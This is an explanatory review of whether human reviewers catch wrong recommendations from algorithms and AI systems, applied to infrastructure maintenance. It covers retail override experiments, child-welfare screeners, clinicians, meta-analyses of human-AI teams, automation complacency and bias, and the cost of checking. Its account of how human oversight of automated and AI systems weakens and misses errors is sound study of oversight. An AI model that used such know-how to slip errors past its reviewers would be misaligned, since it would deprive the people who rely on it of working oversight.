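The gain in profit also varied with how much money a product made. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by their gross margin in the year before the experiment. The top group accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, and the top three together for 107%, because adjustments to some of the less profitable products lost money. Among established products, the merchants still changed the forecast for 79% of those with low margins, compared with 82% of those with high margins.

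If the chain had limited adjustments to the top three groups, it might have made slightly more money with less than a third of the work. This is a retrospective calculation, and the chain did not test such a rule. The calculation also doesn't show why the merchants did better on profitable products. They may have tried harder, known more about those products, or both.

Forecast accuracy and profit did not always improve together. Adjustments raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the accuracy gain for large suppliers' products was too small to distinguish from chance. A utility could be misled in the same way if it judged its engineers only by the share of cases they got right.

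Overrides lost money in the first experiment and made money in the second, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. In the first, a merchant could veto the algorithm's decision, and the disputed products were ones it had already identified as poor sellers. In the second, a merchant supplied a number and left the stocking decision to the algorithm. An engineer who corrects a pipe's estimated risk but leaves the ranking to the software would be working as the merchants did in the second experiment.

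*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* supports giving the algorithm more control over how it uses human judgment. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, an algorithm that learned how much weight to give people's judgment made more accurate forecasts than people who adjusted the algorithm's forecasts themselves.

### Old habits at Zara

Some overrides reflect habit more than information. The fashion retailer Zara built a system to recommend prices for its clearance sales, and in a 2008 pilot it raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, traced much of this to the managers' previous method, which focused on clearing stock. Managers were more likely to override the system when a product had more weeks of stock left, even though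 their goal was to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, they also overrode its recommendations more often when they had more prices to set.

Zara then added the revenue measure to the managers' screens, with no significant effect on how often they followed the system. Later it added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. The study is stronger evidence about why managers departed from the system than about which departures lost money.

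The size of an override does not reliably indicate its quality. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one earlier study in which overrides helped only when they were small, and another in which they helped only when they were large.

### How closely these settings resemble infrastructure

| Decision | What staff knew that the model did not | When results appeared | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
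| Repairing trucks | The cost of a repair that week; private knowledge of faults not measured | Days to weeks | Hundreds of dollars for a needless repair, $5,000 to $10,000 for a breakdown |
| Keeping or removing car parts | Probably suppliers' news about new parts | Months | A lost sale or wasted shelf space |
| Adjusting parts forecasts | Probably similar news | Months | A lost sale or excess stock |
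| Setting clearance prices | Little sign of private information | About a week | Lost revenue; managers could not raise the price again during the sale |

Truck maintenance is the closest match to infrastructure maintenance, particularly for bus fleets, pumps and generators with many sensors. But truck technicians get unusually good feedback. Each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, and breakdowns occur in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, so a technician can expect to see a breakdown every week or two. An engineer responsible for large transformers may wait years for a failure, and so has far fewer chances to learn when an alert deserves attention.

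Errors also do much less harm in the truck study than in many infrastructure jobs. The extra $60 in breakdown costs per truck amounts to about one more breakdown per year for every 83 trucks, which is small compared with the $300 saved on repairs to each truck. The same trade would be hard to defend for gas mains or railway signals. Nearly four in five truck breakdowns happened without a high-severity alert beforehand, so it would be a serious mistake for an operator to treat the absence of alerts as proof of safety.

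Maintenance planners could easily become attached to an old rule, as Zara's managers did when setting prices. A planner who has spent 20 years replacing mains in order of age may keep doing so after a model starts ranking them by risk. Before treating those overrides as local knowledge, the utility should check whether the old rule would have produced the planner's list.

The retail experiments involve thousands of small decisions whose errors average out, unlike a mistake that leads to a burst trunk main. They are more useful for showing where experts are likely to know something the model does not. A water company that installs a new type of valve has no failure history for it, and an engineer who talks to the manufacturer may hear of a defect long before it appears in the data. The experiments suggest that experts have less to add for older assets, but this depends on good records. A car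 part that has been on sale for ten years has ten years of sales data, but Flint did not know what many of its pipes were made of, even after they had been in the ground for decades.

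## Can reviewers tell which recommendations are wrong?

The merchants' profit figures show whether a set of overrides was profitable overall, but not how often reviewers recognise a wrong recommendation when they look at one. Agreement rates don't show this either. Two engineers can each accept 80% of a model's recommendations even if one catches most of the bad ones and the other rejects every fifth one regardless of its quality.

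Judging a reviewer requires both rates from the earlier formula for the value of review: the shares of wrong recommendations (*h*) and right recommendations (*f*) that the reviewer rejects. Here they also cover recommendations to do nothing. The rate of over-reliance is 1 − *h*, and the rate of under-reliance is *f*. A reviewer who rejects at random has *h* equal to *f* on average. If *h* is higher than *f*, the reviewer has at least a little ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

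The table compares three imaginary reviewers of the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each reviewer rejects 20.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | *h* | *f* | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 75% | 6% | 90 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 68 |
| C | 7 | 13 | 35% | 16% | 74 |

Accepting every recommendation would give 80 correct decisions. Reviewer C has some ability to detect errors, and is about twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but still makes fewer than 80 correct decisions.

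If each case has only two options, reversing a wrong recommendation makes it right. Review then changes the share of correct decisions by (1 − *π*)*h* − *πf*, where *π* is the share of recommendations that are right. The change is positive only if

*h*/*f* > *π*/(1 − *π*)

With a model that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. (Unequal costs of error change these figures.)

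Researchers often report measures that don't show whether the AI system was right. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight reported how often participants agreed with the system, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer.

*h* and *f* don't measure whether the advice changed a person's answer, since people may accept a correct recommendation only because they had already reached the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed recording people's answers before they see the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

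### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

Researchers can rarely measure how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones in real work, because doing so requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare office let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) measure this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

The county's call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from administrative records. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong score, though it was usually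 close to the correct one. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, screeners were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

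The screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory because of the fault, so *h* was 43% and *f* was somewhat below 34%. The difference is modest, but *f* overstates the screeners' errors, because they could have good reasons not to investigate a high-risk family, such as a recent investigation.

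A screener who ignored the scores and relied on the records would produce much the same pattern, but these screeners did not ignore the tool entirely. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71%.

A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was good. The home visits provide some independent support. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

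Screeners could find these errors because they still had access to the county's records, which contained the information that the model had read as zero, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A maintenance engineer is in a similar position if a data link fails and the model receives a repair count of zero for a pump whose work orders list four repairs. The study provides much less evidence about whether people notice a model's mistakes when its inputs are correct.

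### What an override log can prove

A utility cannot tell from its records alone whether its engineers can recognize wrong recommendations. Schechtman and colleagues, who studied the college advisers, explain why. They define an "expertly targeted" action by three conditions, which also apply to repairs.

Consider machines with identical recorded data, some of which make a noise unknown to the model. Let *e*(noisy) be the amount by which a repair raises a noisy machine's chance of staying in service, and *e*(quiet) the same for a quiet machine. Repairing a noisy machine is expertly targeted if:

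- *e*(noisy) > 0, so the repair helps;
- the noise makes the engineer more likely to repair the machine;
- *e*(noisy) > *e*(quiet), so it matters that the engineer chose a noisy one.

An engineer who repairs every machine fails the second condition, and one who reacts to a harmless rattle fails the third.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of the data, the actions and the outcomes cannot establish whether expertise was involved. They construct two situations that produce identical records, though only one situation involves expertise. For example, repaired machines may run well because the repairs worked, or because the engineers picked machines that would have run well anyway.

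The researchers could test a weaker condition. They paired students whose recorded data were nearly the same, randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs, and checked whether the real actions were more closely related to later results than the shuffled ones. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, but three of those five were associated with worse results. For example, students had lower grades later if their advisers had raised problems with their progress, probably because advisers did this with students who were already struggling.

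Maintenance records can mislead in the same way. If engineers add machines to the repair list because they sound bad, those machines may break down more often than the rest even when the repairs help. A manager who compared the two groups could mistake the best reviewers for the worst.

### Clinicians and the missing label

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to mark the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Software suggested ten concepts for each term, and the clinicians could search for others.

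Clinicians generally sensed when the list was inadequate. They searched further for 17% of the terms where it contained the right label, and for more than 80% of those where the software had failed to include it. For seven of the clinicians, the researchers also removed the right label from a quarter of the less obvious terms, which the software would normally have got right. These clinicians searched further for only 73% of the altered terms, and marked and labelled 53% of them correctly, compared with 76% for the other clinicians. They had apparently learned where the software tended to fail and were less alert when it failed elsewhere.

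In a later stage, the software marked many of the terms and filled in a label for each. Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct labels, but the median clinician left 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. *h* was therefore about 83% and *f* was below 1%, which is excellent discrimination and far better than needed for a tool that gets 85% of its labels right.

Clinicians given pre-filled labels marked a median of 58% of the terms the software had left blank, against 74% for those without pre-filled labels. Only three clinicians worked without the labels, but results for the same people across the two stages show a similar difference. All but one of those who received pre-filled labels found a smaller share of such terms in the second stage than in the first. They didn't notice the change, and said in the exit survey that the labels had made the other terms easier to mark.

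This seems to conflict with the child-welfare study, where screeners were best at catching cases that the model had underrated. The likely reason is that screeners had to decide about every call, whereas nothing prompted clinicians to check unmarked words. An engineer who receives a list of 100 pipes to dig up is more like the clinicians, because the list omits the other 900 pipes.

Being good at the task did not protect clinicians from accepting wrong labels. One clinician with above-average accuracy in the first stage accepted 58% of the wrong labels, while the most sceptical, whose accuracy had been below average, accepted 8%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern among teams answering questions with AI help. Teams of middling ability used the help best, while a strong team rejected too much good advice and a weak team accepted too much bad advice.

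### Agreement as a false sign of accuracy

People also look for signs that a recommendation is sound, but some of these signs mislead them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

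When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Showing participants more of how the system worked therefore made its advice more persuasive but did not help them find its errors.

When two independent sensors in a power station agree, they are usually better evidence than one, so an operator would be right to give agreement some weight. But agreement can mislead when the readings share a fault, such as when two temperature estimates depend on the same damaged cable. An AI system can also confirm a person's mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams ordinarily passed up 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct help, but they passed up 64.5% when one of the AI systems had repeated their wrong answer.

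### Two minutes to decide

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians on 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In six of the cases, a simulated AI system summarised the patient's data and made a recommendation on each question. Of these 12 recommendations, nine were right and three were deliberately wrong.

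The clinicians gave the opposite answer in 36 of the 71 decisions where the recommendation was wrong (*h* = 51%) and in 69 of the 203 where it was right (*f* = 34%). The ratio of *h* to *f* was 1.5, but it needed to be almost 3 for the clinicians to improve on the recommendations. Their final answers were right in 61% of these decisions, whereas accepting every recommendation would have given 74%.

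In 29 of the 36 correct rejections, the clinician had already chosen the right answer before the recommendation appeared, so most of these rejections were not detections of an error. Clinicians had also chosen 26 of the 34 wrong answers that matched a wrong recommendation before they saw it. They tended to keep their first answer whatever the system recommended. They kept a right answer in 29 of 31 instances after seeing wrong advice, and switched from a wrong answer in only 15 of 66 after seeing correct advice.

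The wrong recommendations therefore did little damage, but the right ones also helped less than they could have. Mastrianni and colleagues had picked borderline cases, and the advice came after many participants had made up their minds. Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI support, though the clinicians still did not do as well as the system's own recommendations.

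### Against the better of the two

That result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

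The researchers measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of those without. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

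The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments with the same design illustrates both outcomes:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

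Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird results support this, because accuracy can rise from 73% to 90% only if people correct at least 63% of the AI's errors. People in the hotel task may have been like Reviewer C, with some ability to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers. If they had caught 40% of the errors, rejecting about 20% of the correct answers would still have brought accuracy down to 69%.

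The comparison with the better of the two therefore shows only whether an organisation concerned solely with average task performance would have done better to use the person or the AI alone. It doesn't measure *h* or *f*, or include the benefits of accountability or of avoiding the most expensive mistakes. The benchmark is also demanding, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, whereas a utility has to choose in advance. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro notes that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

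The main limitation for infrastructure is that participants in the hotel and bird tasks had no knowledge equivalent to having seen the pipe in the trench. The average loss of 0.23 is a good reason to doubt that a reviewer with only the model's data will improve on a stronger model, but it is weaker evidence about an engineer who knows a decisive fact missing from that data.

### Experiments that left no chance to learn

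The experiments may also have underestimated people by giving them little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) is a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback.

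Without feedback, people and AI together scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, and with feedback they scored 0.12 above. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers, where the figures were −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues think explanations help only when people can find out whether the AI was right.

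That is plausible, but the evidence is tentative. No study in the set varied feedback alone, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways. The estimate of +0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero.

A newer and much larger synthesis does not overturn the original finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

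The pattern has therefore held despite a change of technology and an almost entirely new set of studies. However, the synthesis excludes simple classifiers, so it covers an assistant that drafts a maintenance plan but not a basic model that ranks pipes. It also found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results from paid volunteers may not apply to engineers. The same caution applies to the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of which used novices.

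### Which infrastructure reviewers can notice errors

Reviewers are more likely to detect a wrong recommendation if they can check it against evidence that does not come from the model. Pipe engineers often have old drawings, repair logs and colleagues who remember the street. Such records help only if they are reliable, and Flint's were not. Technicians can open the machine. An operator who sees only the model's output, or readings from the same faulty sensor that caused the model's error, has much less to check the recommendation against.

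Reviewers can also spot wrong recommendations better if they are good at the task without the model. But even with the alert tool, Harris and Yellen's truck technicians ranked breakdown risks less accurately than the researchers' model, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. Most utilities probably don't know how their engineers would compare, because to find out, they would need the engineers to make predictions without the model for assets whose condition later becomes known.

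Feedback varies even more. Truck technicians see breakdowns often, but engineers who review pipes rarely learn when they have cancelled a necessary dig. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. Engineers who hear only about needless digs could also learn to cancel too many, raising *f* without anyone noticing.

The groups differ most clearly in how much time they had. An engineer with weeks to review a list can look up the records, as the child-welfare screeners did. A control-room operator facing an urgent alarm is more like the emergency clinicians, who often decided before they saw the advice.

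Most of these experiments were also too short to show whether reviewers' attention declines over months of mostly correct recommendations. The child-welfare data cover about 16 months of use, but those screeners had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Utilities will face the same question when engineers who learned to judge pipes and machines unaided retire.

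## Why checking weakens when a system is usually right

Reviewers can quickly become less attentive when they work with a reliable model. In flight simulators, people have started to miss an automatic system's failures after about 20 minutes. They have also followed wrong instructions even when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted them. Psychologists have measured both habits since the 1990s, mostly in aviation, but it is harder to say when checking less is a mistake.

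### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is a lapse in keeping watch, in which people check a system less because it is usually right. For example, a plant operator may stop glancing at a pressure gauge because the alarm has always caught problems. Automation bias affects a particular decision, in which someone follows an automated cue instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. For example, a technician may order a new bearing on the system's advice without looking at the vibration readings.

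People make an *omission error* when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, and a *commission error* when they follow a wrong recommendation. Complacency mostly leads to omission errors, and automation bias can lead to either. The clinicians who labelled medical notes made omission errors when they missed terms the software had not labelled, and commission errors when they kept its wrong labels.

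### From Bainbridge's warning to the first experiment

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants, described the problem ten years before anyone measured it in this form. She argued that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Earlier studies had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She wrote that making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, for example by opening a valve further as a leak grows.

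*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the idea on 40 people in a flight simulation. During four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

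After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the failures it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended both on having other work to do and on the system's reliability staying constant.

A planner who only reviews a list of pipes is closer to the people who only monitored, while one who also answers the phone and schedules crews is closer to those who also had to fly. But the sessions were short, so people who only monitor may not do as well over an eight-hour shift.

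### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes experiments that measured omission and commission errors separately. In the first, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft, watched four gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

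| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures in its column. Skitka's discussion gives a slightly better result for the events the aid missed, but only the 3.6 fits the total.)

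The aid improved performance overall, leading to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. But if a mistake on one of those 12 had been twice as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The students followed about two in three of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Asking engineers in a survey whether they trust a model may therefore be a poor way to judge how carefully they check it.

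Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so careful pilots may have been more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also tended to remember cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's explanation from memory of why a recommendation looked sound may be unreliable.

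### Experience and training

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. They found complacency in both beginners and experts when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, and wrote that simple practice does not overcome it. They found automation bias in beginners, experts and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

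Experience can reduce how often wrong suggestions mislead a reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

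The conclusion about training is a little too strong. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs after receiving different instructions. Students told only that they *could* verify the aid's instructions averaged 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Those taught about automation bias and its typical errors averaged 2.59, a third fewer. Telling students that they *must* verify, adding a second crew member and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had no reliable effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version.

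A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to doubt, whereas they have to remember to check when the aid gives no instruction.

### How attention moves elsewhere

A person with several tasks can look at only one at a time, so checking the automated task takes time from the others. If the person keeps finding nothing wrong with the automated task while the other tasks keep needing a response, their attention shifts to the other tasks, even if they never decide to stop checking.

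The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Rare errors are also hard to recognise, even when a reviewer checks for them. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong, and a warning sign is ten times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. By the odds calculation used earlier for the noisy machine, the sign raises the chance of an error from 0.5% to only 4.8%. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation with that sign would be wrong about 19 times in 20. To improve accuracy by reversing recommendations, the reviewer must be more than 199 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. That usually takes direct evidence,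 such as a photograph of the pipe or a recent work order, and people tend to stop gathering it for every case.

### One error every ten working days

If this reviewer sees 20 recommendations a day, a wrong one arrives about every ten working days. Suppose they fully check a quarter of the cases, chosen without any idea which are wrong, and catch 90% of the errors in those. They then catch 0.25 × 0.90, or 22.5%, of all errors. The table shows other rates of checking, assuming 22 errors in a year of 220 working days.

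| Share of cases fully checked | Share of errors caught | Working days between catches | Errors accepted in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 11 | 2 |
| 50% | 45% | 22 | 12 |
| 25% | 22.5% | 44 | 17 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 222 | 21 |

This reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the cases they check, but 17 of the year's 22 errors still get through, so a manager who heard only the 90% figure would be badly misled.

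The reviewer's own experience is misleading too. Someone who checks a quarter of the cases will find no errors in almost two months out of three. In those months, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model made no mistakes or made them only in the unchecked cases. An ordinary month therefore would not show the reviewer that checking half as much had let more errors through.

### When checking less makes sense

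Checking less is not necessarily a mistake. If a full check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and costs $10, the reviewer in the example spends an average of $2,222 for each error caught. Checking is worth its cost only if

*qdL* > *c*

where *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss it prevents and *c* the cost of the check. A needless excavation at $2,500 would just justify these checks. If the model improved until only one recommendation in 1,000 was wrong, each error would have to cost more than $11,000. A utility that kept checking every case for the sake of a $2,500 excavation would then be wasting its engineers' time.

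A researcher needs to know how much checking would have been best before calling someone complacent. A low detection rate alone can't show complacency, because a person with other work to do should sometimes accept missing an error.

Some people do seem to choose to check less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had been doing well. One described carelessness as a problem of discipline more than awareness. But others did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One of them, for example, found that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

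*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* compares how people monitored a flight simulation with a calculated best strategy. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the others at least part of the time, which suggests that some of what researchers call complacency is a mistake. The model also implies that the best rate of looking doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. This conflicts with the formula above, in which a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Whether checking less is a mistake therefore depends heavily on the costs a researcher assumes.

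In Skitka's first experiment, skipping checks is harder to explain as a good use of time. The gauges were on the same screen and always right, so checking took only a glance. If students had been saving their attention for steering, they should have steered better with the aid, but they did not steer significantly better.

To choose a sensible rate of checking, a reviewer also needs a reasonable idea of how often the model is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* reports that telling an AI reviewer that 3% of the figures were wrong, when the true share was 30%, cut its checking by an average of 7.2 lookups. Human reviewers usually have to estimate the error rate from the mistakes they find, and they find fewer as they check less. If a change at the plant raised the model's error rate from one in 200 to one in 50, a reviewer checking 5% of cases would go from catching one mistake a year to catching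 one every 11 weeks. The reviewer could take months to notice the difference, while the model made two mistakes a week.

Even if a reviewer checks as often as is sensible given their own trade-offs, the organisation may need more checking. The engineer may be right to spend the afternoon on something else, but if the utility has told its regulator that an expert reviews every recommendation, it still has to explain 17 accepted errors a year.

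### Warnings that people stop answering

Too many false alarms can lead people to neglect a useful system, the opposite of over-relying on it. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call this neglect "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse". They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and blame many of these alarms on designers who did not consider how rare the hazard is.

Suppose a dangerous overload develops in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm sounds in 99% of overloads and 1% of normal hours. In 10,000 hours it will sound about 101 times, and only one of those alarms will be real. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss the overload.

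This complicates the choice of threshold, because the cost-loss rule assumes that people keep responding to alarms even when a low threshold produces more false ones. In the first section's table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the number of faults found from 75 to 93. But if crews followed 95% of the recommendations at the higher threshold and only 75% at the lower one, and skipped the rest at random, they would make 25 more digs at the lower threshold and find 70 faults instead of 71. A utility that wants to lower its threshold should find out how its crews respond to more false alarms.

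Ignoring alarms can be sensible for the same reason that checking less can be. The truck technicians did not make prompt repairs after most high-severity alerts, yet Harris and Yellen estimated that few of their decisions were wrong. Ignoring alarms becomes dangerous when people dismiss a whole class of them without looking for signs that one is real.

An operator who has learned that most of a system's alarms are false may ignore them but still assume that no alarm means no problem. Raising the alarm threshold would make alarms easier to believe, but it would also make that assumption more dangerous because the system would miss more real problems.

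### Skills that fade

Reviewers who check less also practise less. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends years monitoring an automatic process may be inexperienced by the time a fault demands unusual skill. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom lessons are a weak substitute. Calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor is also out of practice.

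Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered about a similar problem with screeners hired after the risk score was introduced. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

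Loss of skill reinforces complacency. If the reviewer in the worked example lost enough skill that a full check caught 60% of errors instead of 90%, the share of all errors caught would fall from 22.5% to 15%, with no change in the number of checks. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in which people who rely on AI become worse at judging when to trust it. It acknowledges that losing a narrow skill can be harmless if the tool is highly reliable, as with mental arithmetic and calculators. Classifying pipes is also a narrow skill, but a pipe classifier is wrong far more often than a calculator.

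There is less direct evidence of skill loss among reviewers than of missed errors. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and listed the loss of process knowledge through inactivity as a long-term effect. The research covered settings such as aircraft and power stations, and they left open how far it applies to office work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that better automated checking reduces the benefit of learning to check by hand. A manager could then cut the training budget for good short-term reasons and discover the loss of skill only when the automated check failed.

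### Tests with current AI systems

Most of the older experiments used simple alarms and flight instruments. Modern AI systems write code and medical assessments, which take longer to check than a gauge and can look finished when they are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions.

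Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). Of those who did not fix it, 79% rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five, which suggests they had not knowingly accepted a risk to save time. Participants who fixed the defect spent almost 11 minutes on the task, while the others spent about six. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

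A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Across all the tasks, having seen a visible failure earlier made no difference, so the short-lived effect is plausible but needs a larger test.

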